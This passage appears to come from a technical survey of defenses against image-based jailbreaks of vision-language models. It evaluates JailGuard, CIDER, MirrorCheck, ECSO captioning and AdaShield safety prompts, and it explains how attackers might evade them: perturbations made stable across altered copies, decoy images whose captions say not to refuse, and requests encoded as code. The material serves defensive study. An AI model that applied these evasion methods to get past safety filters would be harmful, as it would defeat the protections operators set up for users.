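| Faint perturbations fail but visible ones succeed | Too little noise, or an estimated level that doesn't respond to the attack | Set a higher fixed level |
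| Clean accuracy keeps falling while accuracy under attack has leveled off | Too much noise | Go back to the previous level |
| A much larger perturbation budget barely lowers accuracy | The test attack is too weak | Fix the attack before trusting the result |

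## Detecting attacks by altering the input and comparing the results

A detector can alter an image more heavily than a purification defense can. A purified image has to stay good enough for the model to answer from, whereas a detector uses altered copies only to decide whether the model should answer, and the model then works from the original. These detectors rely on attacks being fragile. Blurring a photo of a dog slightly barely changes the model's answer about its breed, but an optimized perturbation or an elaborate jailbreak prompt often stops working after a small change. Some altered copies of an attack therefore get a harmful answer while others get a refusal, and the detector treats that disagreement as a sign of an attack.

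### JailGuard: eight copies and a threshold

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JAILGUARD*, built a detector on this idea for both text and images. It has 18 ways of altering an input. Eight are for text:

- replacing, inserting or deleting characters at random, or adding punctuation;
- swapping words for synonyms;
- translating the request into a random language and back;
- inserting or replacing characters mostly in the sentences with the most repeated words, because jailbreak templates tend to repeat names and instructions (this counts as two methods).

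Ten of JailGuard's alterations are for images: flipping horizontally, flipping vertically, rotating by up to 180 degrees, cropping and resizing, covering a small area in black, inverting bright pixels, removing color, blurring, shifting colors, and reducing the number of color levels. By default, JailGuard randomly picks one of three for each copy of an image, choosing blurring 45% of the time, rotating 34%, and reducing color levels 21%.

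The procedure has six steps.

1. Make eight altered copies of the request.
2. Send each copy to the protected model and collect the answers.
3. Turn each answer into a vector by averaging standard word vectors.
4. Compute the cosine similarity $S_{i,k}$ between every two answers, which gives a table of eight rows and eight columns.
5. Divide each row by its sum, so that it has the form of a probability distribution, and measure how far apart every two rows are.
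6. Treat the request as an attack if any of these distances reaches a threshold, or if all eight answers are refusals. Otherwise, let the model answer the original request.

The distance in step 5 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$Q_i(k) = \frac{S_{i,k}}{\sum_m S_{i,m}}, \qquad D_{i,j} = \sum_k Q_i(k)\,\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

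The threshold is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

### A worked example

For a small example, suppose JailGuard makes only four copies. An honest user asks what a photo shows, and each pair of answers has a similarity of 0.95. The first row of the table is (1, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95). Dividing it by its sum gives (0.260, 0.247, 0.247, 0.247). The other rows contain the same numbers in a different order. The divergence between any two rows is 0.0007, far below the threshold of 0.025, so the model answers.

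Now suppose the photo contains an optimized perturbation. Three copies still get a harmful answer, and any two of these answers have a similarity of 0.95. The fourth copy gets a refusal, which has a similarity of 0.6 with each of the other three answers.

| Answer | Similarities | After division by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| First harmful answer | 1, 0.95, 0.95, 0.6 | 0.286, 0.271, 0.271, 0.171 |
| Refusal | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 0.214, 0.214, 0.214, 0.357 |

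The divergence of the refusal's row from the harmful answer's row is

$$0.357\log\tfrac{0.357}{0.171} + 0.214\log\tfrac{0.214}{0.286} + 2 \times 0.214\log\tfrac{0.214}{0.271} \approx 0.10$$

That is about four times the threshold, so JailGuard reports an attack. One refusal is enough to trigger a report even with the usual eight copies, where the same similarities give a value of 0.06.

The same sensitivity causes false alarms. If an honest user asks for name ideas and the four answers have similarities of only 0.7, the divergence is about 0.035 and JailGuard reports an attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that such open-ended requests were the main cause of false alarms. Even a question with one right answer can trigger one. When asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, the model sometimes worded its answers so differently that the divergence reached 0.11.

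### How often JailGuard is right

JailGuard's image tests used MiniGPT-4 with 400 attacks and 600 harmless inputs. Half of the attacks were optimized perturbations and half were images containing harmful words, and all of them had succeeded against the undefended model. JailGuard caught 88.25% of the attacks, with an accuracy of 82.9% across all inputs. Its reported precision of 74% implies about 124 false alarms among the 600 harmless inputs, or roughly one in five. In the text tests, which used GPT-3.5, it caught 86.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 13.8% of harmless requests.

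A false-alarm rate of one in five is far too high for most services. If 10 of every 1,000 images are attacks, JailGuard would catch about 9 of them and also flag about 205 harmless images. JailGuard could do worse on ordinary traffic, because Zhang, Zhang and colleagues chose the alterations and thresholds using 70% of the dataset and then reported accuracy on all of it.

Going from 2 altered copies of the input to 32 raised the share of image attacks caught from 60% to 100%, but overall accuracy usually peaked between 6 and 14 copies and then fell. Each extra copy is another chance for a harmless request to get an odd answer and set off a false alarm. If that chance is 3% per copy, eight copies give a false-alarm rate of about 22%.

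Checking eight copies requires eight extra model calls for each request. Running them as one batch delays the start of the real answer by about one or two seconds and, on MiniGPT-4, needs about 25% more memory. Four to six copies require less computation but detect somewhat fewer attacks.

JailGuard also depends on the protected model's own refusals, so it is least effective on the models that most need a detector. If a model would comply with the harmful request even without the attack, its answers still agree after the input is altered, and JailGuard misses the attack. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran JailGuard on five models against optimized perturbations. It detected 94% of the attacks on GPT-4V and 77.5% on Qwen-VL, but only 39.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 32.25% on InstructBLIP.

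### CIDER: denoise the image and watch its embedding

Xu and colleagues proposed CIDER, a detector that compares the image with the typed request using the image and text encoders of LLaVA-1.5-7B, without calling the protected model. The idea is that an image optimized to draw out harmful answers takes on some of the harmful request's meaning, so its embedding moves closer to that of the request.

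The test covered 40 harmful requests, each paired with five optimized images and five clean photographs. For almost every request, the optimized images were more similar to the text than the clean ones were. But similarity varied a lot from one request to another, so no single cutoff separated the two groups. The *change* in similarity after denoising separated them better, because denoising removes some of the perturbation, which makes the optimized images less similar to the request.

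CIDER therefore works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity between the typed request and the incoming image.
2. Clean the image with a diffusion model in 350 steps, and compute the similarity again every 50 steps.
3. If the similarity has dropped by more than a threshold τ at any of these points, refuse with a fixed message.
4. Otherwise, send the original image and the request to the model.

This method uses denoising only to detect the attack. When Xu and colleagues gave the model the denoised images instead, many of the harmful requests still succeeded.

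CIDER detected 79.7% of 800 attacks, and this rate doesn't depend on which model CIDER protects. The attacks have limited variety because they combine 160 requests with only five optimized images.

### The threshold is a chosen false-alarm rate

CIDER flags an input when the drop exceeds a threshold, τ, which has to be chosen separately. Xu and colleagues ran clean images through the detector and set τ so that 95% of them passed. With 200 clean pairs, for example, τ would lie between the tenth and eleventh largest drops, leaving ten false alarms. The choice of τ therefore sets the false-alarm rate, here 5%. An operator who accepts a 10% rate can lower τ and catch more attacks.

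The chosen false-alarm rate holds only for inputs like those used to set τ. Xu and colleagues used clean photographs paired with harmful requests that had little to do with them, whereas an honest user usually asks about something in the picture. Denoising removes detail, so it may also lower the similarity between an honest question and its image. The false-alarm rate on real traffic could therefore be much higher than 5%. An operator should set τ using real users' questions and the images sent with them.

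The share of requests that are attacks also matters. If 1% are attacks, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests produces about six false alarms for every attack it catches. Sending flagged requests to a slower check, such as a guard model, would do less harm than refusing them.

### MirrorCheck and ReCon: compare with a reconstruction

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) checks for a mismatch between an image and the model's description of it. The protected model describes the image, a text-to-image model generates a new picture from the description, and an image encoder is used to compare the two pictures. If an attack has made the model describe a dog as a bus, the new picture shows a bus and the similarity is low.

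With ten encoders, the average similarity for the captioning model UniDiffuser was 0.67 for clean images and 0.42 under one attack, and detection accuracy was 92%. On LLaVA, with a different attack, the averages were closer together (0.71 and 0.60) and accuracy was 84.5%. Fares and colleagues chose the threshold that maximizes the difference between the share of attacks caught and the share of clean images flagged. That rule doesn't account for how rare attacks are, so an operator with mostly honest traffic would want a stricter condition for flagging an image.

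MirrorCheck suits attacks that make the model misdescribe an image, which a jailbreak image may not do. If the image shows a list of harmful instructions and the model describes it accurately, the picture generated from that description could closely match the original, and the attack would go undetected. A short answer such as "yes" also gives the text-to-image model nothing to draw, which means many services would have to request a description separately and then wait for the picture to be generated.

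A more recent defense is ReCon (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the detectors that reconstruct a second view of the input, but leaves it out of the comparison of defenses because no public implementation was available.

### MMJ-Bench: three defenses on the same models

In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran JailGuard, CIDER and the safety prompt AdaShield on the same six open models, all now old. They tested CIDER only on optimized perturbations and AdaShield only on images that carry harmful content, because each was built for that type of attack. In the AdaShield-A version, a language model refines the prompt. The table gives averages over the six models. The last row is the score, from 0 to 100, on MM-Vet, a test of general abilities such as recognizing objects, reading text and doing math.

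| Attack success rate (%) | No defense | JailGuard | CIDER | AdaShield-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 25.1 | 12.0 | – | 0.9 |
| HADES | 26.4 | 16.3 | – | 2.8 |
| Optimized, 16/255 | 36.5 | 24.1 | 4.3 | – |
| Optimized, 64/255 | 36.6 | 26.5 | 12.0 | – |
| Optimized, no limit | 39.8 | 25.9 | 2.8 | – |
| *General ability score* | 29.8 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 29.5 |

CIDER stopped most optimized attacks but lowered the general ability score by about 35%. Because it either refuses or passes the original image to the model, almost all of that loss must come from refusing harmless questions. It evidently refused far more than 5% of them, which suggests that the 5% false-alarm rate set on mismatched pairs didn't carry over to real questions.

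JailGuard reduced ability even more and stopped fewer attacks. On MiniGPT-4-7B, the ability score fell from 22.7 to 4.4. Weng and colleagues used only rotation instead of the default mix of alterations. Rotating a picture by up to 180 degrees can easily change the answer to a harmless question, so the default mix might have lowered the score less. AdaShield-A left the average score almost unchanged, but it halved the score on LLaVA-1.5.

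The results for LLaVA-1.5 also help explain why JailGuard does badly on weakly aligned models. LLaVA-1.5 complied with 59% of the harmful requests when given a blank image and 58.5% when given an optimized image at 16/255. The perturbation didn't increase compliance, so disrupting it could hardly change the answers. JailGuard detected 41% of these attacks.

### CIDER on image renders

In 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested CIDER on six kinds of image render from a suite of eleven attacks. CIDER could barely tell the attacks from harmless images. A random attack image showed a larger drop in similarity than a random harmless one 51.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless images, CIDER caught 1% of the attacks. To block half of the attacks, it had to block half of the harmless images too.

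At thresholds that lowered benign utility by up to ten points, CIDER didn't reduce the share of harmful requests that succeeded with at least one attack in the suite. Even when it blocked 9% of attack inputs, every request that had succeeded before still succeeded with some other attack.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues later found that the version of CIDER behind these scores had compared embeddings in the wrong space. They have corrected the code but not repeated the test. They also used a simpler denoiser that cleans each image once, instead of the diffusion model with its repeated checks. They say the result is not evidence about the strength of the published method, and a faithful version might separate the images better.

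CIDER is still likely to struggle with renders. A render has no optimized noise to remove, and denoising changes clean black letters on white very little. In these attacks, the harmful request is in the picture and the typed text is only a harmless placeholder, so CIDER compares the image with the wrong text. Xu and colleagues designed CIDER for optimized perturbations and suggest using text recognition to detect words in images.

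Compressed file size isn't a substitute for altering the input and comparing the results. When Chen and colleagues used it to screen for CS-DJ, they had to flag 67% of harmless tiles to catch 80% of the attack tiles.

### Making an attack stable

An attacker who knows about JailGuard can try to make every altered copy produce the same harmful answer. If this works, the answers agree and the attack looks like a benign request. To optimize a perturbation for this, the attacker averages the gradients over random blurs, rotations and color reductions, the same method testers use against random purifiers.

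To escape detection, however, the attack must succeed on all eight altered copies. If each copy succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all eight succeed with probability $p^8$, which is 43% for $p = 0.9$ and 0.4% for $p = 0.5$. In practice, copies of one image tend to succeed or fail together, so the attacker's chances are probably better than this. A majority vote over cleaned copies fails once about half of them carry the attack. JailGuard is much harder to evade, but it raises more false alarms because a single odd answer counts against an honest user as well.

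Some attacks produce consistent responses across altered copies even when the attacker hasn't designed them to. Large letters remain readable after blurring or reducing the colors, which may be why JailGuard barely affected the MML attack in Jia and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o. Requests near the edge of what a model refuses can also go undetected. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt about a fictional character who has to carry valuables across a border unnoticed. Models tend to treat it as an ordinary writing request, so their responses to altered copies differ too little for the detector to flag.

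The adaptive test in *JAILGUARD* covers only text and one weakness. The attacker added harmless sentences full of repeated words so that the targeted alterations would fall on those sentences instead of the jailbreak. On 200 prompts, detection fell from 90% to 84% with targeted replacement and from 84% to 82.5% with targeted insertion. The attacker did not try to make the answers agree, which is the more direct way to defeat the detector. MMJ-Bench doesn't cover what this test omits, because none of its attacks were designed with these detectors in mind.

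An attacker who has CIDER's encoders and denoiser could also optimize the image so that its similarity to the request doesn't fall during denoising. This may be easier than beating a purifier, because the model receives the original image whenever CIDER doesn't flag it, so the perturbation doesn't have to work after denoising.

MirrorCheck tries to prevent this kind of optimization by choosing the text-to-image model and the encoders at random for each request and adding a little noise to the encoders' weights. Fares and colleagues report that it still performs well against an attacker who knows all the models, and they argue that the randomness makes such attacks "computationally intractable". Almost the same claim was made for random resizing before attackers defeated it by averaging over the random choices. Before relying on the claim, an operator should want to see MirrorCheck tested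 against an attack that averages over many choices of models and noise.

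## Replacing the image with a caption

Caption conversion replaces the image with a text description, so that the safety behavior the model learned on text applies. Purifiers and detectors still let the model answer from an image. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced ECSO, the best-known version of caption conversion.

ECSO grew out of an experiment on 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless photograph that the model didn't need in order to answer. All five VLMs tested gave harmless answers almost every time without the photographs, but adding them reduced the rate to about 20% for four of the models.

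Zou and colleagues later found a likely reason in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Adding an image moved the models' activations toward the region that harmless text requests occupy. The shift pointed mostly in that direction in successful attacks (cosine similarity above 0.7) but hardly at all in failed ones (below 0.2).

The models were also good at recognizing harmful answers. Gou and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them harmful, and the five VLMs classified between 87% and 97% of them correctly. When the VLMs judged the image and the request instead of the answer, their accuracy was between 61% and 90%. But the harmless answers all came from ordinary instruction data, so this test is weak evidence of how well the models judge borderline cases.

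### ECSO's four steps

Suppose an image contains only the words "hack into someone's bank account", and the user asks for detailed steps to carry out the activity shown.

1. The model answers as usual. In this example from Gou and colleagues, it starts to list the steps.
2. The model receives the request and its own answer, and says yes or no to whether the answer is harmful. If it says no, the user gets the first answer and the procedure ends. Here it says yes.
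3. The model describes the image with the request in view. It reports that the phrase about the bank account appears in black letters.
4. The program removes the image. It sends the model the caption and the original request, with an instruction to answer in a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL way". The model now refuses to give instructions on hacking.

An ordinary request therefore takes two model calls, and a flagged one takes four.

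The captioner needs the question because a short description can't include everything in a picture. When asked about a photo of two elephants, the model answered correctly using a caption written for the question, which gave the animals' positions, but incorrectly using a general caption that omitted them. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general ability, ShareGPT4V-7B scored 66.5% without a defense, 66.1% with ECSO and 65.8% with general captions. The differences are small because ECSO captioned only about 4% of the questions. On those questions, general captions reduced accuracy by roughly another 7% compared with ECSO.

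Showing the question to the captioner also has a drawback, because the captioner may begin to answer it. In one of Gou and colleagues' examples, the image showed a heading about making illegal drugs above an empty numbered list, and Qwen-VL-Chat's caption filled in three items. They were harmless (the first was to find a chemistry teacher), and the model refused in the last step. Even so, an operator should treat captions as possibly harmful text and not show them to users.

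### Results on older models

The main test used MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests in which most of the harmful content is in the image. The table gives the share of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over eight categories such as fraud and hate speech.

| What the image contains | No defense (%) | ECSO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A generated picture | 85.0 | 95.4 |
| Written keywords | 48.1 | 90.3 |
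| A picture with written keywords | 48.8 | 86.4 |

Gou and colleagues list undefended averages of 31.7% and 32.1% for the last two rows, but their category results average 48.1% and 48.8%. These higher averages are consistent with the gains they report, 42.2 and 37.6 points.

With a picture and keywords, the harmless rate rose from 25.8% to 92.8% for illegal activity but only from 69.7% to 76.2% for pornography. The ECSO average of 86.4% is higher than the 81.9% the model reached when given the harmful requests as plain text. Gou and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety instruction in the last step.

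Removing the image also makes answers safer. On the harmful requests paired with harmless photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmless answers 91.8% of the time with ECSO, but 85.6% when the last step kept the image alongside the caption. Keeping the image reduced safety more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the image.

The last step can't be safer than the text model that performs it. On five other MM-SafetyBench categories, including financial advice and political lobbying, LLaVA-1.5-7B met the benchmark's standard only 10.5% of the time on plain text. ECSO raised the rate for pictures with keywords from 2.2% to 2.5%. The standard for these categories is unusual, since it counts financial advice without a disclaimer as unsafe, but the result shows that captioning doesn't add rules the text model never learned. Training a text model to accept images sometimes also makes it less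 safe. When Gou and colleagues used InternLM-XComposer's original language model for the last step, the harmless rate on the requests with photographs rose from 81.6% to 89.0%, but this required keeping two language models in memory.

Zou and colleagues tested ECSO independently and also found large gains. ECSO cut FigStep's success rate from 62.4% to 9.7% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 25.3% to 9.5% on Qwen-VL-7B.

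### How much ability ECSO costs

The two groups disagree about how ECSO affects answers to ordinary questions. Both tested it on MM-Vet, a benchmark of 218 questions. Gou and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.5 without ECSO and 30.6 with it. Zou and colleagues found that the same model's score fell from 30.5 to 25.4, and that Qwen-VL-7B's fell from 40.9 to 30.3.

The two versions must have captioned very different numbers of images. In Gou and colleagues' test, the self-check wrongly flagged one of the 218 MM-Vet questions (0.46%). Changing one answer can move the score by at most half a point, so a five-point drop requires many more captions. An operator can tell which result to expect by logging how often the self-check flags ordinary requests.

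Captions help the model's ability more than its safety. Refusing whenever the self-check finds harm would be at least as safe as generating a new answer. When Gou and colleagues tried refusals on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model scored 30.0 on MM-Vet and 63.8 on MMBench, compared with 30.6 and 64.2 with captions. The last two steps are useful mainly when the self-check flags a harmless request by mistake, because the user still gets an answer.

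### What captioning can miss

If the self-check misses a harmful answer, the user receives it unchanged. The self-check also tests only for harm. When a perturbed product photo makes a shopping agent choose the wrong item, the answer is just a product number, so the self-check does not flag it and ECSO never captions the image.

The captioner receives the same image as the model, including any attack in it. Gou and colleagues showed MiniGPT-4 an image optimized to draw out harmful text and asked for hate speech against humanity. The caption itself was hate speech. The model still refused in the last step, but this is a single example, and the attacker had not designed the image to survive captioning.

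Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that does target the caption. They disguised harmful requests as unfinished code and attached an image chosen so that its caption would include an instruction not to refuse. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 6% when the image was unrelated to the request and 78% with no defense. The 24% is probably too high, because most of the 12 successes were code outlines that did nothing harmful. But the test covered only 50 requests and one model. It also kept the disguised request in the typed text, which left out the more obvious attack on a captioner, putting that request inside the image.

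Captioning doesn't remove harm from the user's typed text, because the last step includes the original request. The self-check includes it too, so a jailbreak written in the text may also influence the verdict.

### Why ECSO barely helped Qwen3-VL-8B

*Risk Awareness Injection* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) reports that ECSO, a captioning defense, lowered the average attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B only from 18.81% to 18.16%. The drop is small mostly because of the benchmark, JailBreakV-28K, so it is weak evidence that captioning no longer works.

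Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) built most of the *JailBreakV* benchmark from jailbreaks for text-only models. They tried nearly 90,000 jailbreak prompts on eight language models, kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models, and paired each with four kinds of image: blank, random noise, a natural photograph and a generated picture. The prompts worked whatever the image was. Some prompts put the request in a ready-made template, some use persuasion, and some, which the benchmark calls "logic", disguise the request with indirect wording or a fictional scenario.

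The table shows Wang and colleagues' results, averaged over the four kinds of image. AdaShield is the safety prompt from the earlier comparisons, and ShiftDC is Zou and colleagues' correction of the model's activations. CoCA adjusts the probabilities of the model's next words. Risk Awareness Injection, the paper's own method, adds the embeddings of words such as "violence" to the image tokens that most resemble them.

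| Attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B (%) | Templates | Persuasion | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 52.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 18.8 |
| ECSO | 51.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 18.2 |
| CoCA | 50.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 18.1 |
| ShiftDC | 12.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| AdaShield | 12.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| Risk Awareness Injection | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Templates account for almost all of the undefended average. These are typed jailbreaks selected because they worked against text models, so replacing a blank or random image with a caption removes nothing the attack needs. Every model also had a long safety instruction in its system prompt, so even the first row had some protection. The result is weak evidence about attacks in which the image contains the harmful content.

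Wang and colleagues also tested such attacks, using MM-SafetyBench, but their figures for ECSO there are not usable. For each of five models, the ECSO rate in every category is 92% of the undefended rate, apart from rounding. Separate test runs would not produce a constant ratio. The figures for general ability have a similar problem. On nine of eleven scores from the MME test, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.6-7B lose exactly the same number of points with ECSO, to two decimals. The JailBreakV-28K results don't show either pattern, but they come from the same paper and also deserve some caution.

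### Unrelated images and encoded requests

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence on how ECSO handles harmful text. In their main attack, they split a harmful request into words, store the words in reverse order in Python code, and ask the model to complete the program. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, this worked 83% of the time with or without ECSO. When they attached an unrelated image, it worked 84% of the time without ECSO but only 10% with it.

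A blank white image worked almost as well, with a rate of 14%, probably because ECSO runs its checks only when a request includes an image. A caption of a blank image gives the model no information about the request, so the benefit probably came from the self-check and the second attempt under a safety instruction. If so, an operator could run those two steps on text-only requests without attaching an image.

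The size of the effect depended on the model. For the code attack, ECSO's success rates were 45 points lower with an image than without one on InternVL3-8B and 46 points lower on Pixtral-12B, but only 13 points lower on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the judge. Four judges scoring the same code-attack answers gave rates that differed by a factor of two to four, mainly because they disagreed about unfinished code.

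Attaching an image to every request would be a bad defense because, even without ECSO, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on harmless requests from 11% to 78%. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried attaching an image only when a small model classified the text as encoded. This returned the refusal rate to 11% and cut the code attack's success rate from 89% to 10%. But the small model detected only 12% to 16% of requests rewritten as formal logic, and that attack's success rate fell only from 49% to 42%.

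### Captioning every image on a newer model

ECSO assumes that a language model is safer with a caption than a VLM is with the image. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCap*, tested something close to this on Qwen3.5, a recent open model. They compared its answers directly from the image, its answers after it described the image, and answers from a separate text model, Qwen3-4B, that saw only the description. The table gives average scores on five safety tests and six tests of visual ability, where higher is better.

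| How Qwen3.5-4B was used | Safety, chat version | Vision, chat version | Safety, base version | Vision, base version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 57.0 | 56.4 | 38.3 | 53.3 |
| Describes the image, then answers | 50.4 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 53.1 |
| Text model answers from the description | 39.4 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 44.3 |

Captions made answers less safe and less accurate for the chat version, which had already been trained to follow instructions, but somewhat safer for the base version, which lacks most of that training. Captioning seems to help when the text model is safer than the VLM. That was true of the VLMs Gou and colleagues tested, but it isn't true of every newer one. The choice of text model also matters. When Ma and colleagues gave the same captions to Qwen3-14B instead of Qwen3-4B, the safety average rose from 39.6 to 44.3.

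These tests leave out two parts of ECSO, the self-check and the safety instruction. ECSO replaces only answers that the model has judged harmful, so it is unlikely to lower safety as much as captioning every image did here.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to write captions that mention safety-relevant details. After training, the chat version scored 57.1 for safety when it described the image first, almost the same as it had scored before training when it answered directly. The base version improved much more, to 59.4. This retraining is mainly relevant to developers who start from a base model.

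### Richer and more selective captions

Other successors try to lose less information or to run the defense less often. *DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) makes two altered versions of the image, one that marks the regions a vision model attends to most and least, and one without the background. GPT-4o describes both, and another model reads any visible words. The protected model gets all of this along with the user's text and an instruction to refuse if the combination could lead to harm.

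To avoid refusing ordinary questions, DefenSee first compares each request with a small set of harmful and harmless examples. It runs the full procedure only when the request closely resembles a harmful example or differs enough from all the harmless ones. With DefenSee, attacks from MM-SafetyBench succeeded against MiniGPT-4 less than 1.70% of the time. However, MiniGPT-4 is an old model and GPT-4o is much better at describing images, so the result doesn't show how well a model can protect itself with its own captions. The comparison with examples also needs tuning for each service, because harmless but unusual requests will trigger the defense.

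*SIA* (2025) takes the opposite approach and captions every image. The model then reasons about the user's intent and takes it into account when answering. This could help when the picture and the text are harmful only in combination. But the captioner doesn't receive the question, so its captions can omit the detail the answer depends on, as in the elephant example.

### When captioning is worth its extra calls

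Most of ECSO's extra model calls are self-checks. If the self-check flags 30 of 1,000 requests, ECSO makes 2,060 model calls instead of 1,000, and only 60 of the extra calls are for captions and new answers. Each self-check produces just one word, but the user has to wait until the first answer is complete and checked. An operator who already runs a guard model on the answers can use its verdict instead of the self-check and add captioning with few extra calls.

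An operator can easily test whether captioning will help by collecting requests in which the harmful content is in the image, then running each one with the image and again with a caption in its place. If the model refuses clearly more often with captions, the last two steps of ECSO are worth trying. Otherwise, replacing flagged answers with a plain refusal is simpler and safer.

The operator should also run ordinary questions through the caption route, including ones the self-check would normally let pass, to see how many can still be answered correctly without the image. Questions about the main objects in a photo often can be. Questions about receipts, charts or screen layouts are much more likely to fail, and for those a caption may be little more useful than a refusal.

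## Writing defensive prompts

A defensive prompt adds an instruction telling the model to check the request for harm and to refuse if it finds any. Unlike caption conversion, which can leave out details that a question depends on, this method keeps the image. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it works only if the model can already recognize the harm and then follows the instruction. The model may fail to connect an innocent-looking question with a dangerous scene, or it may read harmful words in an image and carry on with the task anyway. A defensive prompt can also make the model refuse ordinary requests.

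### One fixed prompt

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdaShield*, wrote the prompt that many later studies use for comparison. The fixed version, AdaShield-S, gives the model four instructions:

1. Examine the image for text or objects that suggest harmful, illegal or dangerous activity.
2. Consider the image and the typed request together.
3. If the content is harmful, answer "I am sorry".
4. Otherwise, carry out the request safely and correctly.

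The table compares it with AdaShield-A, the adaptive version. In the keyword columns, an answer counts as a successful attack unless it contains one of about 40 phrases, such as "I am sorry" or "avoid". The judge column uses a GPT model to classify each answer as harmful or not. MM-Vet is the general ability test from earlier comparisons.

| Model and defense | MM-SafetyBench ASR, keywords (%) | FigStep ASR, keywords (%) | FigStep ASR, judge (%) | MM-Vet score |
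|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, none | 75.8 | 70.5 | 87.2 | 36.8 |
| AdaShield-S | 24.4 | 26.1 | 35.6 | 35.2 |
| AdaShield-A | 15.2 | 10.5 | 22.3 | 36.3 |
| CogVLM, none | 83.6 | 85.2 | 62.7 | 50.0 |
| AdaShield-S | 16.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.9 |
| AdaShield-A | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2, none | 65.8 | 95.7 | 3.3 | 14.8 |
| AdaShield-S | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| AdaShield-A | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.9 |

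On MiniGPT-v2, the fixed prompt appears to cut FigStep's success rate from 95.7% to zero, but the judge rated only 3.3% of the answers given without it as harmful. The prompt therefore reduced harmful answers by only about 3 percentage points. It also cut the model's general ability score by nine tenths, presumably because the model refused almost everything.

Small changes in wording had large effects. When Wang and colleagues deleted the last instruction, CogVLM's MM-Vet score fell from 45.9 to 14.3. When they replaced "I am sorry" with a general request not to engage, attacks on CogVLM from MM-SafetyBench succeeded 74.7% of the time instead of 16.1%. They conclude that a prompt has to specify how to refuse. That may be right, but part of the difference could come from the scoring, because the keyword test checks for the same phrase that the prompt dictates.

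No single wording worked best on every model. With a shorter prompt that told the model to check only the image, FigStep attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on LLaVA, compared with 26.1% with the full prompt. On CogVLM, they succeeded 24.4% of the time with the shorter prompt and never with the full one. Operators therefore have to test a borrowed prompt on the model they plan to use.

### A pool of prompts

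AdaShield-A prepares many prompts in advance and picks one for each request. To build the pool, a program works through a small set of harmful requests:

1. The VLM answers a request with the current prompt in place.
2. If the answer is harmful, a second language model reads it along with the failed prompt, and writes a new prompt with a reason for the change.
3. The two steps repeat until the VLM refuses.
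4. The program tries the new prompt on other harmful requests. If it works there too, GPT-4 rephrases it for variety, and the program stores the successful versions with the original request.

When a user sends a request, CLIP turns its image and text into vectors, and the program finds the most similar stored request. If the similarity is above 0.7, it adds the matching prompt. Otherwise it treats the request as harmless and adds nothing. Wang, Liu and colleagues found in *Appendix For AdaShield* that raising this threshold improved the MM-Vet score but let more attacks through.

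AdaShield-A kept MM-Vet scores no more than a point below those of the undefended models. On LLaVA, it added 0.06 seconds to an ordinary question, while the fixed prompt added about a second. But MM-Vet is an easy test of the skip rule. FigStep pairs its images with a stock sentence about filling in a numbered list, so new FigStep attacks resemble the stored ones much more closely than MM-Vet questions do. An honest user's photo of a half-finished list would be harder to classify.

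Retrieval itself contributes little. MM-SafetyBench attacks on LLaVA succeeded 15.2% of the time with the closest-matching prompt and 18.2% with a random prompt from the same pool. In MMJ-Bench, Weng and colleagues tested six older models on MM-SafetyBench and measured average attack success rates of 3.5% with the fixed prompt and 2.0% with the adaptive one.

An operator should read every prompt in the pool before using it. Both attack benchmarks treat legal, financial and health advice as forbidden, so a prompt that makes the model refuse all such questions improves the score. One published example instructs the model to refuse any activity related to finance. Another, about political lobbying, mistakenly instructs the model to carry out the request if it *violates* the guidelines.

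### Letting a classifier choose the rules

*SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) uses a classifier to choose the instructions. A separate model, such as GPT-5-mini, assigns the image and text to one or more of 45 categories. Each category has a list of dos and don'ts, and most have one of two actions, block (refuse) or reframe (steer toward safe information). A few requests go forward unchanged. For a hacking request, the rules allow general security advice but not working attack code. If several categories apply, SHIELD applies the strictest action. It then puts the rules and the action before the request and sends everything to the VLM.

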